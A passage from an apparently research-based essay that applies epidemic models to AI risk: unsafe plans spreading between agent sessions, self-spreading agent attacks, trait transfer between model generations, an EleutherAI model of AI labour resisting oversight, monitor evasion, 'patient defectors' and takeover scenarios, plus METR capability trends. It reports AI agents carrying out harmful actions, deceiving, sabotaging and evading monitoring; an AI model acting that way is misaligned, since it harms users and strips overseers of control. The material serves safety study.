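The histories came from a version of Alibaba's Qwen model with weakened refusals. In each, the model had inspected the task and was about to take the forbidden action. A log that the tested agent could not alter recorded whether the agent then took the action.

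Four model routes, meaning models reached through a particular provider, could process these histories in their original format. Wu and colleagues ran each scenario once per route and condition:

| Model route | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct malicious request | Harm after exposure to an unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
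| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Exposure raised the rate of harm by 5 to 45 percentage points over the direct request, although the objective, tools and target were the same. The DeepSeek result is unlikely to be due to chance, because nine scenarios changed from harmless to harmful and none changed the other way. The five-point increase for Qwen could easily be noise, because two scenarios became harmful and one became harmless. Qwen already complied with nearly every direct request.

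The low rates of harm on normal tasks can't show that first deviations are rare, because an agent that causes no harm in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The experiment does support the other half of the argument, that agents which rarely cause harm on normal tasks can be very likely to continue harm that is already under way.

How likely an agent is to carry out an inherited plan depends on the form in which the plan arrives. Wu and colleagues also cut the histories to roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters of their length. DeepSeek never carried out the forbidden action with these partial histories, but did so 85% of the time with the full version. This difference is not a sign of good judgement, since all of DeepSeek's partial runs timed out or ended with the task unresolved. The faster GLM model carried out the action in 6 of 60 partial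 runs, and in all six the cut had left a complete action in the text. Agents seem much less likely to act on an unfinished plan, even a long one, than on a fully specified next step.

Even one model may therefore not have a single q. The tests also presented the histories to the recipient as its own earlier work. A recipient might defer less to a message from an unknown agent, so q could be lower for such messages than in the tests.

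### From an adoption rate to a threshold

An outbreak grows when d, the number of handoffs per unsafe session, exceeds 1/q. If we take the harm rates after exposure as illustrative values for q, this threshold is 2.5 for the faster GLM model (q = 0.4) and about 1.05 for Qwen (q = 0.95). A session that posts its plan to a board where a dozen other agents read it would exceed both thresholds.

Unsafe behaviour that would die out among agents running a resistant model can keep spreading among them if they are mixed with agents running a more susceptible one. If each unsafe session makes two handoffs, R₀ is 0.8 in a population of GLM agents and 1.9 in a population of Qwen agents. If one handoff always goes to a GLM agent and the other to a Qwen agent, each unsafe session produces an average of 0.4 unsafe GLM sessions and 0.95 unsafe Qwen sessions, so R₀ is 1.35. Wu and colleagues use the next-generation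 matrix for mixed populations, with one entry for each pair of models.

As with unapproved tools in a company, unsafe sessions can be numerous while R₀ is below 1. At R₀ = 0.8, one first deviation leads on average to 0.8 further cases, then 0.64, then 0.512, and so on. The total, counting the first, is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. At R₀ = 0.95, it is 20. A company with 100 first deviations a month would have 500 unsafe sessions at R₀ = 0.8 and 2,000 at R₀ = 0.95, but the outbreak would not sustain itself in either case. If the monthly count rose, the count alone would not show whether agents were deviating more often on their own or infecting each other more.

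Wu and colleagues decline to report an R₀ for any real system. They call it "a deployment parameter to estimate", and they lacked the data to estimate it because they had not measured how often sessions take in each other's text or how quickly unsafe sessions recover or get shut down. They examined 14 publicly documented test set-ups to see whether contact was possible, and confirmed in one that two seemingly separate runs could exchange information by default. This shows that a path between sessions exists, but not how often agents would find and use it. The benchmark also had no third agent to receive the plan from the recipient, so nobody observed an outbreak over several steps.

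The missing contact rate can determine whether an attack keeps spreading. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a deliberately designed attack on agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source platform, and the attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. If every contact carried that same chance of a new infection, an infected agent that met five others would infect about 3.2 of them on average. If it met only one, the average would be 0.63, and the attack would die out.

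### Spread over several steps

Researchers have simulated infectious attacks on AI agents since at least 2024. In a simulation called Agent Smith, an image designed to make a model break its safety rules spread from one agent's memory through a population as agents interacted in pairs. Another simulation, Prompt Infection, did the same with text. Several experiments in 2026 measured how transmission changes as such attacks pass from agent to agent.

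*Share-Borne AI Virus* calculates a reproduction number from observed transmission. It reconstructs who infected whom as users exchanged documents in 12 runs, each with 30 simulated assistants. Assistants infected in the first 15 time steps infected 1.66 others on average. The averages for the four models ranged from 1.3 to 2.1, but each is based on only 19 to 30 early cases. The highest would be about 1.4 without a single assistant that infected 19 others.

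Such outliers fit the pattern across all the runs, in which 53% of infected assistants infected nobody and the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. An average from a few dozen cases is unreliable because it depends so much on whether one of these prolific spreaders is included. In the same runs, the assistants whose documents were read by the most others were the largest spreaders, so a company could learn much about its risk in advance by measuring how widely its agents' documents circulate.

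The growth rate was even less stable than R. Infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two steps, because the assistants exchanged documents at a limited rate. That is growth of 5% per step when 10 assistants are infected and 2.5% when 20 are. With an R of 1.66 and the observed generation interval of 10 steps, the formula r = ln(R) / T instead gives a constant doubling time of about 14 steps.

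These values of R also come from a deliberate attack. The researchers refined the text for each model until it spread, which took about 4,000 trial runs for GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four. An unsafe plan that an agent stumbles on during its work has not been refined this way and might spread much less easily.

If a plan keeps circulating until the number of unsafe sessions levels off, R may be easier to estimate than the speed of spread. In a model without immunity, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R, however long that takes. A steady share of 60% would imply an R of 2.5. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) simulates a similar situation, in which agents in a crowd catch alarm from each other. When it fits the model to single runs, the transmission and recovery rates are poorly determined, but their ratio, which is R in this model, is fairly stable. However, no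 single pair of rates fitted both the rise of alarm and its later course. The simulation also tracked alarm rather than an unsafe plan, and a method that works best after the spread has levelled off gives little early warning.

### How much depends on the agents' instructions

The chance of adoption can change far more easily for AI agents than for people exposed to a virus. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured this chance along chains of up to ten steps. At each step, an infected agent exchanged messages with a clean one, and both then lost their working text, so the idea survived only if the second agent had saved it to its files. The paper gives the same threshold for spread as the Tencent model. If each meeting passes the idea on with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially when agents meet more than 1/p others.

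When the instructions were to carry out a particular action, p depended heavily on where the agent had stored them. If they were in the file of standing instructions that the agent loads at startup, it passed them on in 55% of meetings, which puts the threshold at about 1.8 contacts. If they were in another file, it passed them on in 17% of meetings, which puts the threshold at about six. Agents that had stored them in another file often did not try to pass them on, because they had overlooked or dismissed their own notes.

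Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and some models resisted completely. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, deleted the instructions and warned the other agent. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions made them almost immune, even when the researchers tried to develop versions that would get past the warning. Recovery can also spread, because some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the idea from their files.

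Ideas that spread through private messages did not spread when agents read them as posts on a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues identified several attempts to spread ideas on the real Moltbook, but found no evidence of very successful spread. An R measured in one deployment is therefore a poor guide to R in another, and a company may make a recent estimate useless by adding one paragraph to its agents' instructions.

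### What to count as a case

In some of the chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, the rate at which an idea infected agents did not fall as its ideology faded. For example, a message about the supremacy of AI merged with the agents' default instructions to be helpful, and late in the chain an infected agent was offering to write monitoring scripts. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) found that a bias planted in one agent weakened but persisted as it passed through a network of six.

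This makes the stock ambiguous, since an investigator could count every session that passes the text on or only those that act unsafely because of it. The first count could grow while the second shrinks, and only the second is directly relevant to human control.

The plan can also survive when no session is following it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one shared document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps, long after its author had last touched it. In another run, a line of infection produced no new cases for 23 steps and then resumed. Similarly, at OpenAI, a later set of agents rediscovered the message board and adopted a method of signing messages that earlier agents had developed there. In this respect an unsafe plan is more like cholera, which can persist in a water supply, than influenza. Resetting every infected session would bring the number of infected sessions to zero,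 but the next agent to open the file could start the outbreak again. The number of handoffs, d, would have to include agents that read the text after the session that wrote it has ended.

Companies could collect much of the missing data because agents, unlike people with influenza, leave written records. Wu and colleagues recommend experiments that track which session read which text and what the session then did. At OpenAI, METR eventually traced almost any message on the board to its author. But this took six days on site and about $400,000 worth of AI use, and the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, whose errors they did not always catch. The investigators began on 29 July, more than two weeks after Hugging Face had locked out the last of the attackers.

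## The share of AI labour that resists oversight

A company can clear an unsafe plan from an AI session by resetting the session, but a trait trained into the model's weights comes back in every new session. AI systems already write much of the code, training data and tests for their successors, so such a trait could pass from one generation of models to the next. In 2026, David Johnston of the research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model of this process, the most direct attempt so far to give loss of control a growth variable.

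The stock in the model is the uncooperative share, the fraction of AI labour in AI development that resists human oversight and tends to pass this trait to later systems. The model counts labour in meaningful tasks, so a system that behaves uncooperatively in 5% of its tasks contributes 5% of its labour to the uncooperative pool, and nobody has to classify the whole system as good or bad. Of the candidates so far, the uncooperative share has the clearest link to human control, because people increasingly depend on AI to check other AI. If most of this AI labour stopped cooperating, people would lose the means to correct it.

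### Leakage, reproduction and coverage

Four quantities drive the share:

- Leakage, k, is the fraction of cooperative work that produces uncooperative AI by accident, for example because a flawed training task rewards cheating. The central estimate is 6.2%, for people and AI alike.
- The relative reproduction rate, k_uu, compares how effectively uncooperative and cooperative labour produce more of their own kind. At the central value of 1 they are equally effective, before any countermeasures.
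- Coverage, c, is the fraction of uncooperative work that existing fixes intercept. In the central estimate, monitoring detects half of all misbehaviour and fixes exist for 56% of what it detects, so c starts at 0.28.
- Evasion lowers coverage. Uncooperative labour develops ways to avoid detection, and AI systems also become harder to monitor simply because they grow more complex.

Let u be the uncooperative share and h the amount of human labour per unit of AI labour. The amount of new uncooperative labour is then

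F_u = (1 − c) × [k(1 − u) + kh + k_uu·u].

The terms in brackets are leakage from cooperative AI, leakage from people, and the uncooperative pool's own reproduction. Fixes remove a fraction c of all three. If F is the total amount of new labour, the share changes according to

du/dσ = γ(F_u/F − u).

The share rises when new labour is more uncooperative than existing labour and falls when it is less uncooperative. The constant γ, set at 1.75, determines how quickly new labour replaces old.

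The clock, σ, advances by one unit each time AI labour grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), rather than with calendar time. If AI labour doubles every five months, which is the central estimate, one unit lasts about seven months. If it grew faster, the share that resists oversight would pass through the same values in less time.

That is only true if safety work speeds up too. EleutherAI estimated how fast problems are fixed from tests that Anthropic publishes with its models, where scores for known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months. If AI labour began to double twice as fast and fixes still took as long, the fix rate per doubling of AI labour would halve. In the simulations, uncooperative labour takes over completely when the fix rate is below the central value.

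### A path that levels off

The central run starts with an uncooperative share of 5% and five units of human labour for each unit of AI labour. About 5.1% of new labour is then uncooperative, so the share barely changes. Once AI does nearly all the work, little human work remains to dilute the uncooperative pool's reproduction. With the same share and coverage, about 8% of new labour would then be uncooperative, and the share would rise.

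AI labour matches human labour after about a year. The share of AI labour that resists oversight crosses 10%, which EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as the high-risk threshold, about 1.4 years later. Its growth then slows. It takes more than five years from parity to pass 20%, and it levels off near 25%.

On this path, the share does not grow at a constant rate. It first doubles in about 2.4 years, takes more than 3.5 years to double again, and never doubles a third time. An exponential fitted to the first doubling would greatly overestimate the later share.

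The share levels off because uncooperative labour doesn't fully replace itself. When AI does nearly all the work, (1 − c) × k_uu is roughly the share's equivalent of R. At the starting coverage it is 0.72, so the share would shrink towards zero if leakage didn't keep adding to it. About 4.5% of new labour is leakage that fixes don't intercept, and reproduction multiplies this by 1 / (1 − 0.72), or about 3.6, which gives a plateau of roughly 16%. Evasion accounts for the rest of the rise to 25%, because it reduces coverage from 28% to about 19%.

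Even when the share of uncooperative AI labour plateaus, the amount keeps growing exponentially, doubling every five months along with all other AI labour. The share is the better measure if control depends on how uncooperative AI compares with the people and systems overseeing it, but the amount matters more if a fixed quantity of such labour could do irreversible damage.

EleutherAI also calculated how far each quantity would have to change, with the others held constant, to keep the share below 10%:

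| Quantity | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Leakage from AI labour | About half the central estimate |
| Relative reproduction rate, k_uu | Below 0.7 |
| Monitoring effort | About three times as much |
| Speed of fixing known problems | About six times as fast |

However fast people fix problems, the share can't fall below about 8%, because they can fix only the problems they have detected. Changing the starting share alone doesn't affect the long-run share, although a different starting share would also imply a different estimate of leakage.

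In the central run, k_uu would have to fall by 30% to bring the share of uncooperative labour below 10%, but raising it by just 4% in the equations removes the plateau. More uncooperative labour then produces more evasion, coverage falls further, and the share climbs towards 100%. Nobody can currently estimate k_uu to anything close to 4% precision.

### How far observation helps

People see only the part of the uncooperative share that monitoring detects. At the start of the central run, this is 2.5%, half of the true 5%. By the plateau, monitoring detects only about a third, so the observed rate is about 8.5% when the true share is 25%. The observed rate therefore rises, but it understates the increase in the true share.

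EleutherAI simulated many possible worlds, with different values for the uncertain quantities, to test how informative the trend in observed misbehaviour is. The share of AI labour that resists oversight stays below 10% in the long run in 35% of these worlds. It does so in 60% of the worlds where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI labour equals human labour, and in 29% of those where it is higher. Measuring misbehaviour when AI labour is five times human labour is more informative, since the corresponding figures are 79% and 22%.

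The reading at parity would produce many false alarms. The three percentages imply that only about a fifth of the simulated worlds give the reassuring reading, and that about two thirds of the worlds that end well give the alarming one. A low reading doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because for every simulated path that ends well, there is one that ends badly and whose observed misbehaviour never differs from the first path's by more than two percentage points.

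The 35% figure depends heavily on the range of values used in the simulations, so it should not be read as a forecast. The simulations drew k_uu uniformly between 0.85 and 1.35, so about three in five simulated worlds had a value above the threshold for takeover in the central run. Letting k_uu and leakage fluctuate over time lowers the figure to between 20% and 29%. A temporary advantage for uncooperative AI can lead to a permanent loss of control, and a temporary disadvantage does little to prevent one later.

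### Testing old models with new audits

Researchers might better estimate the true share through retrospective audits, which apply new tests for misbehaviour to old models. An old model can't develop new ways to hide, so better tests should catch a larger fraction of its misbehaviour. Suppose a first audit finds misbehaviour in 2.5% of a model's tasks, and later audits of the same model find 3.8%, then 4.6%, then 4.9%. If the results level off at 5%, the first audit caught about half. Repeating this for models of different ages would show whether monitoring is catching a larger or smaller share of misbehaviour over time.

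This requires companies to keep old models, the software around them and a representative sample of the work they did. Work that involved web searches is difficult to preserve, because the pages an agent read may have changed or disappeared. The estimate also lags by as long as the tests take to catch up. EleutherAI suggests that companies could allow for this lag by using older, better-understood systems to develop new AI.

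Some early evidence comes from Anthropic's successive reports, which score the same models for misaligned behaviour with newer versions of Petri, an automated auditing tool. The scores tend to rise, but almost any improvement in the tests would raise them, so this provides little support for the rest of the model. The scores are also ratings from 1 to 10, not rates of misbehaviour. A companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* (Johnston, 2026), adds that the scores showed no sign of levelling off, possibly because the models were all fairly recent. Until the scores level off, the method can't estimate the true share.

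A reader of the post asked whether newer tests might produce more false positives. Johnston acknowledged having assumed that they do not, and suggested comparing the results of older and newer tests case by case. Without this check, false positives would count as misbehaviour that the older tests had missed, and the estimated share would be too high.

The post also considers "patient defectors", systems that behave well almost all the time but watch for a rare chance to gain power without being caught. They are a serious problem for a share measured in tasks, because one decisive act of sabotage counts no more than a lie about a minor bug. Johnston replies that watching for such a chance is itself uncooperative, and that defectors with a small share of the labour would struggle to block research that could expose them. If they were spreading deliberately, cooperative researchers with far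 more resources would probably discover their method first. Johnston does not consider these replies conclusive, and they assume that the uncooperative share is already small. The approach could therefore help people stay in a safe position but could not establish that they are in one.

### Whether misbehaviour reproduces itself

The model's most questionable assumption is that all observed misbehaviour reproduces itself. The 2.5% figure comes mainly from two sources. OpenAI's monitoring of ordinary use found deception rates between 1.6% and 4.8%, depending on the model. In Google DeepMind's simulated coding and research tasks, Gemini models committed sabotage in 2–3% of runs, but in less than 1% when the tasks were more natural. Neither source measured whether the behaviour made later models more likely to do the same. A chatbot that falsely tells a customer it has checked a calculation,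 for example, probably has no effect on its successors.

EleutherAI treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating because it expects more of it to become so, though Johnston says the amount of self-propagation today is "almost none". If only a tenth of observed misbehaviour reproduces itself, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5% instead of 25%. The result changes this much because EleutherAI calculated the leakage rate from today's share instead of measuring it independently. It used the rate that would keep that share roughly steady, assuming that k_uu is 1, so a starting share a tenth as large implies about a tenth of the leakage.

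In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls or broadly misaligned behaviour, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers acquired the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. Removing every mention of owls from training data might therefore not stop a preference for owls from spreading. According to Nature Asia, the traits were mostly simple, and more complex ones need further study.

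A trait usually weakens when it passes from a teacher model to a student. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, made teacher models behave less safely and then trained students on harmless data from them. Students based on Llama 2 acquired roughly a quarter to a third of the change, and those based on Qwen2.5 acquired up to 61%.

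*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trait survives many steps, using three chains of models, each ten generations long. Every generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on number sequences produced by the previous generation. When asked for an animal, the original teachers always mentioned owls. The first students did so in 56% of answers and the tenth generation in 21%. After the first step, the trait kept about 90% of its strength per generation on average, and the losses became smaller over time.

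A retention of 90% is not a reproduction number, because each model in these chains had exactly one successor, whereas a widely used model could supply training data for dozens. It is also different from k_uu, which compares the spread of uncooperative traits with that of cooperative ones. Vo and colleagues picked two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of those teachers' output passed the filter, so the trait might fade faster in a typical chain.

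When prompted without the standard instructions used during training, tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still detected a trace of the trait on every test prompt. An audit of behaviour alone could therefore count such a model as free of the trait.

This route between generations may work only under limited conditions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappears when training adjusts all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added ones (a method called LoRA, which needs less compute). The effect also weakens when the instructions differ between training and use.

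Traits can also pass through text that openly expresses them. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs and tracked seven traits, including misalignment and flattery. The traits mostly held steady or faded. When models were trained on generated documents, traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. Models with a growing trait usually became less coherent, which would make the problem easier to notice.

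However, traits reliably grew when each round continued from the previous model and the training also taught the model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original. Restarting each round from the original model mostly stopped this. Whether a trait grows therefore depends partly on how a company trains its models, so k_uu could change whenever the company changes its method.

Repeated training can even make an initially safe model misbehave. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, used 20 harmful requests that their models initially handled safely. In each round, they added a harmless phrase such as "Excellent" to the model's prompt, then trained the model to answer the same way without the phrase. The updated model produced the answers for the next round. On a separate test, Qwen3 14B's rate of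 compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4 14B's rose from 26% to 94%. Larger models deteriorated more. Training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not have this effect, but training on some specially selected ones did.

The first round resembles leakage, because a safe model produces a slightly less safe one. In later rounds the teacher has already changed, so self-propagation may also be involved. The model's equation gives each process a separate constant rate, but the two are hard to separate in this experiment. Complying with a harmful request is also not the same as resisting oversight, so the experiment doesn't provide a leakage rate that EleutherAI could use. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether alignment persists when AI systems repeatedly revise the process that improves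 them.

Even a large programme of such experiments might not produce a single value for k_uu. How well a trait spreads depends on the environment, and laboratories can't easily reproduce the conditions in which companies develop AI. The spread also depends on the best strategy that uncooperative systems have found, so an experiment that misses it will underestimate k_uu. Some uncooperative traits will spread better than others and make up more of the pool, which would raise k_uu over time. Retrospective audits could help estimate only its past values. Johnston puts little weight on the model's predictions because both k_uu and future leakage are so uncertain.

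### A sudden change instead of a gradual one

The uncooperative share could also jump. In AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a system called Agent-3 is mostly helpful but not fully honest. Its successor, Agent-4, works against its developers and plans to make the next system loyal to itself. EleutherAI models this as a sudden rise in leakage to 90%, compared with 6.2% in the central run.

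In the model, such a jump is easier to notice than a gradual failure. The model assumes that new uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding, so observed misbehaviour rises sharply before monitoring deteriorates. Even if monitoring caught only 10% of misbehaviour, a rise in the true share from 5% to 50% would raise the observed rate from 0.5% to 5%. The warning could be much weaker if the new systems could already evade the existing tests.

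For comparison, EleutherAI simulated a gradual path to almost the same end, with constant leakage of about 47%. The true share in the simulation is already near 40% today, but monitoring catches only about 7% of it, so the observed rate resembles the one seen in the real world. Misbehaviour then rises to a near-total takeover with no obvious signal. EleutherAI considers 30% the lowest plausible value for monitoring, well above the 7% simulated here, so the example shows how a failure could stay hidden but is unlikely to describe the present.

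At 90% leakage, holding the share to just over 10% would take about 30 times the central rates of both monitoring and fixing. In the ending of AI 2027 where people regain control, the developers slow AI progress to about a tenth of its former speed and, by EleutherAI's rough estimate, put ten times as much effort into safety. The slowdown gives safety work ten times as long. If the output of safety work grows only with the square root of effort, the extra effort multiplies it by about another 3.2, for a total factor of 32. The match with the required factor of 30 is not strong evidence for either account, because the scenario gives no leakage rate, and 80% or 99% would fit its story about as well as 90%.

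## Capability trends and AI that speeds up AI research

Nobody has measured the uncooperative share directly, but several organisations measure what AI systems can do. The best-documented exponential trend in the field is the growth in models' time horizons, which METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

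### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR uses a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's time horizon, the chance of success is

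p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half for any b. If b were 1, a model with a time horizon of 8 hours would complete 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems usually finish the test tasks several times faster than people, so an 8-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a system can work alone for 8 hours. It also doesn't mean that the system can do everything an employee does in a working day, because the people whose times METR records resemble new hires who have never seen the project before. A 50% success rate can also be an average of very uneven results. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always completed about a third, never completed another third,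 and had mixed results on the rest.

### The newest values and the ceiling of the tests

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed it would reach 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

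*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a growth rate r of about 2.3 per year, or a tenfold increase every year.

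These values are much less certain than the earlier ones, because the best models now solve nearly all the tasks. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged collection had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards was about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

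The November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But at the current pace, adding tasks ten times as long keeps the measurement usable for only about another year. Timing people on tasks that last weeks is also expensive, so METR has to rely more on estimates of how long those tasks would take.

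The doubling time is more robust than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. As with under-reported infections, an error by a constant factor leaves the estimated growth rate unchanged, but one that grows with the length of the task would distort it. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, the recorded times would understate how hard those tasks are, and the estimated growth would be too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

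A second series, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the index and estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Both series indicate that progress has sped up, but the size of the increase is still quite uncertain.

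### A doubling time without a threshold

The time horizon has a growth rate, r, but no reproduction number. Companies build each new model with people, chips and data as well as older models, and the slope of the curve doesn't show how much the older models contributed. The same was true of the smartphone market. The curve also has no threshold between growth and decline, because it tracks the longest time horizon achieved so far, which can stop rising but can't fall. If every company stopped developing AI tomorrow, r would drop to zero, but existing models would remain as capable as they are now.

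Even the growth rate depends on the choice of scale, so a constant doubling time in hours need not mean a constant rate of improvement on other scales. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long METR's tasks take people with how hard they are for AI. Longer tasks are barely harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes, but beyond that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

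The choice of scale matters even more for the Epoch index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as e raised to the power of the score, because this suits its equations. By that definition, Opus 4.8 is about nine million times as capable as 3.7 Sonnet. If the score rises by the same number of points every year, progress is linear on the index's own scale and exponential on the paper's, and no experiment can show which scale is correct.

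Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability lacks a fixed unit. One more degree of temperature always means the same amount of extra heat, but one more point on an AI test does not always mean the same gain in capability. Tests can usually establish which of two models is better, but not how many times better. Infection counts do allow that comparison, because 200 infected people are twice as many as 100.

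### Burtsev's reproduction number for AI research

A growth variable for capability needs a mechanism by which existing AI produces better AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) proposes a reproduction number for this process. An improvement in AI corresponds to a case of a disease, because it speeds up research and so leads to further improvements. Capability, x, is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, so x rises by 1 when the cost falls by a factor of e. This partly avoids the problem of scale, since cost has a natural unit, but the result still depends on which tasks are in the set.

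Three quantities determine the reproduction number:

- The recursive gain, a, is the proportional increase in research productivity that one more unit of capability would bring if nothing were lost on the way.
- The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of this gain that survives the development pipeline. Code that fails review, or an idea that nobody has the chips to test, contributes nothing to the next model.
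- The hardening rate, σ, is the proportional fall in research productivity per unit of capability, as researchers use up the easier ideas.

Suppose for a moment that improvements feed back without delay. The pace of progress, v, is then the product of three things: a baseline B, which depends on staff and spending; the ease of further research, f(x); and the help that AI provides, e^Φ(x). Taking logarithms gives

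ln v = ln B + f̃(x) + Φ(x), where f̃(x) = ln f(x).

One more unit of capability lowers the second term by σ and raises the third by χa. The pace therefore increases with capability when χa is greater than σ, or when

R_AI = χa / σ

is above 1. If a is 0.5, χ is 0.6 and σ is 0.25, R_AI is 1.2. If only 40% of the gain survived the pipeline instead of 60%, R_AI would be 0.8.

The baseline B does not appear in R_AI, so a company that doubles its effective research effort can double its pace without getting closer to the threshold. Burtsev's simulations show how misleading the pace can be. Without feedback, research takes 24 years to reach a level that stands for human-like general ability. In a scenario where R_AI rises to only about 1.06 before falling again, it takes 12.9 years. But the equations imply that doubling the baseline without feedback would be slightly faster, at 12 years.

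The feedback matters more later on. In the same simulations, the path with feedback reaches a much higher level of ability after about 25 years, while the path with a doubled baseline takes 48. Feedback below the threshold can also have a large cumulative effect. In another scenario, R_AI stays well below 1 throughout, yet research reaches the higher level 22 years sooner than without feedback. Burtsev chose the parameters to show different kinds of behaviour, so these times are not forecasts.

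### Growth that is hard to see at first

In practice, an improvement speeds up research only after a delay, τ, while a company builds and deploys the next system. If ξ is the effect on capability of a small extra improvement, Burtsev's equation for it is

dξ/dt = −vσ·ξ(t) + vχa·ξ(t − τ).

The first term is the loss from harder research, and the second is the return on gains made a time τ earlier. Trying a solution that grows as e^(λt) gives λ + vσ = vχa·e^(−λτ). Near the threshold λ is small, so e^(−λτ) is roughly 1 − λτ. Solving for λ then gives

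λ ≈ vσ(R_AI − 1) / (1 + vσR_AI·τ).

Suppose R_AI is 1.2, vσ is 1 per year and the delay is half a year. Then λ is 0.2 / 1.6, or 0.125 per year, and the effect of an improvement takes about 5.5 years to double. The pace of progress follows the same equation, so it would also rise by about 13% a year.

Self-sustaining growth could be under way for years before an analyst could tell it apart from an ordinary increase in staff or computing power. The upper end of METR's interval for the recent speed-up at Anthropic is nearly twice the lower end, and a pace growing by 13% a year would take about five years to increase that much.

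If research were very fast, λ would approach ln(R_AI) / τ. This is the formula r = ln(R) / T from epidemiology, with the development cycle in place of the generation interval. For R_AI = 1.2 and a half-year cycle, the limit is about 0.36 per year, or a doubling time of 1.9 years. Hiring more researchers can't raise growth above this limit unless the new researchers also shorten the cycle.

R_AI changes as research advances, much as R falls when an infection runs out of people to infect. In Burtsev's basic model, as capability approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve, σ rises steeply and R_AI eventually falls below 1. A scientific breakthrough could raise that limit and start another period of self-sustaining growth. Burtsev also considers how companies learning from each other can push a whole industry past the threshold, even if no company would cross it alone.

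Unlike a doubling time, R_AI describes a mechanism and has a threshold. But nobody has measured a, χ or σ well enough to calculate it. Burtsev recommends tracking them over successive development cycles, since they can't be inferred from the slope of test results. This would require measuring how much a better model helps researchers and how much of their additional work ends up in the next model.

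### The elasticity condition and its calibration

Cunningham and colleagues use economics to derive a closely related condition and try to quantify it. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A. If A doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. They ask whether the percentage growth rate of A would keep rising if a company stopped adding staff and chips.

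Their answer uses elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Three matter here:

- α is the response of new efficiency gains to the efficiency already achieved, leaving aside any help from AI.
- η is the response of new efficiency gains to AI capability.
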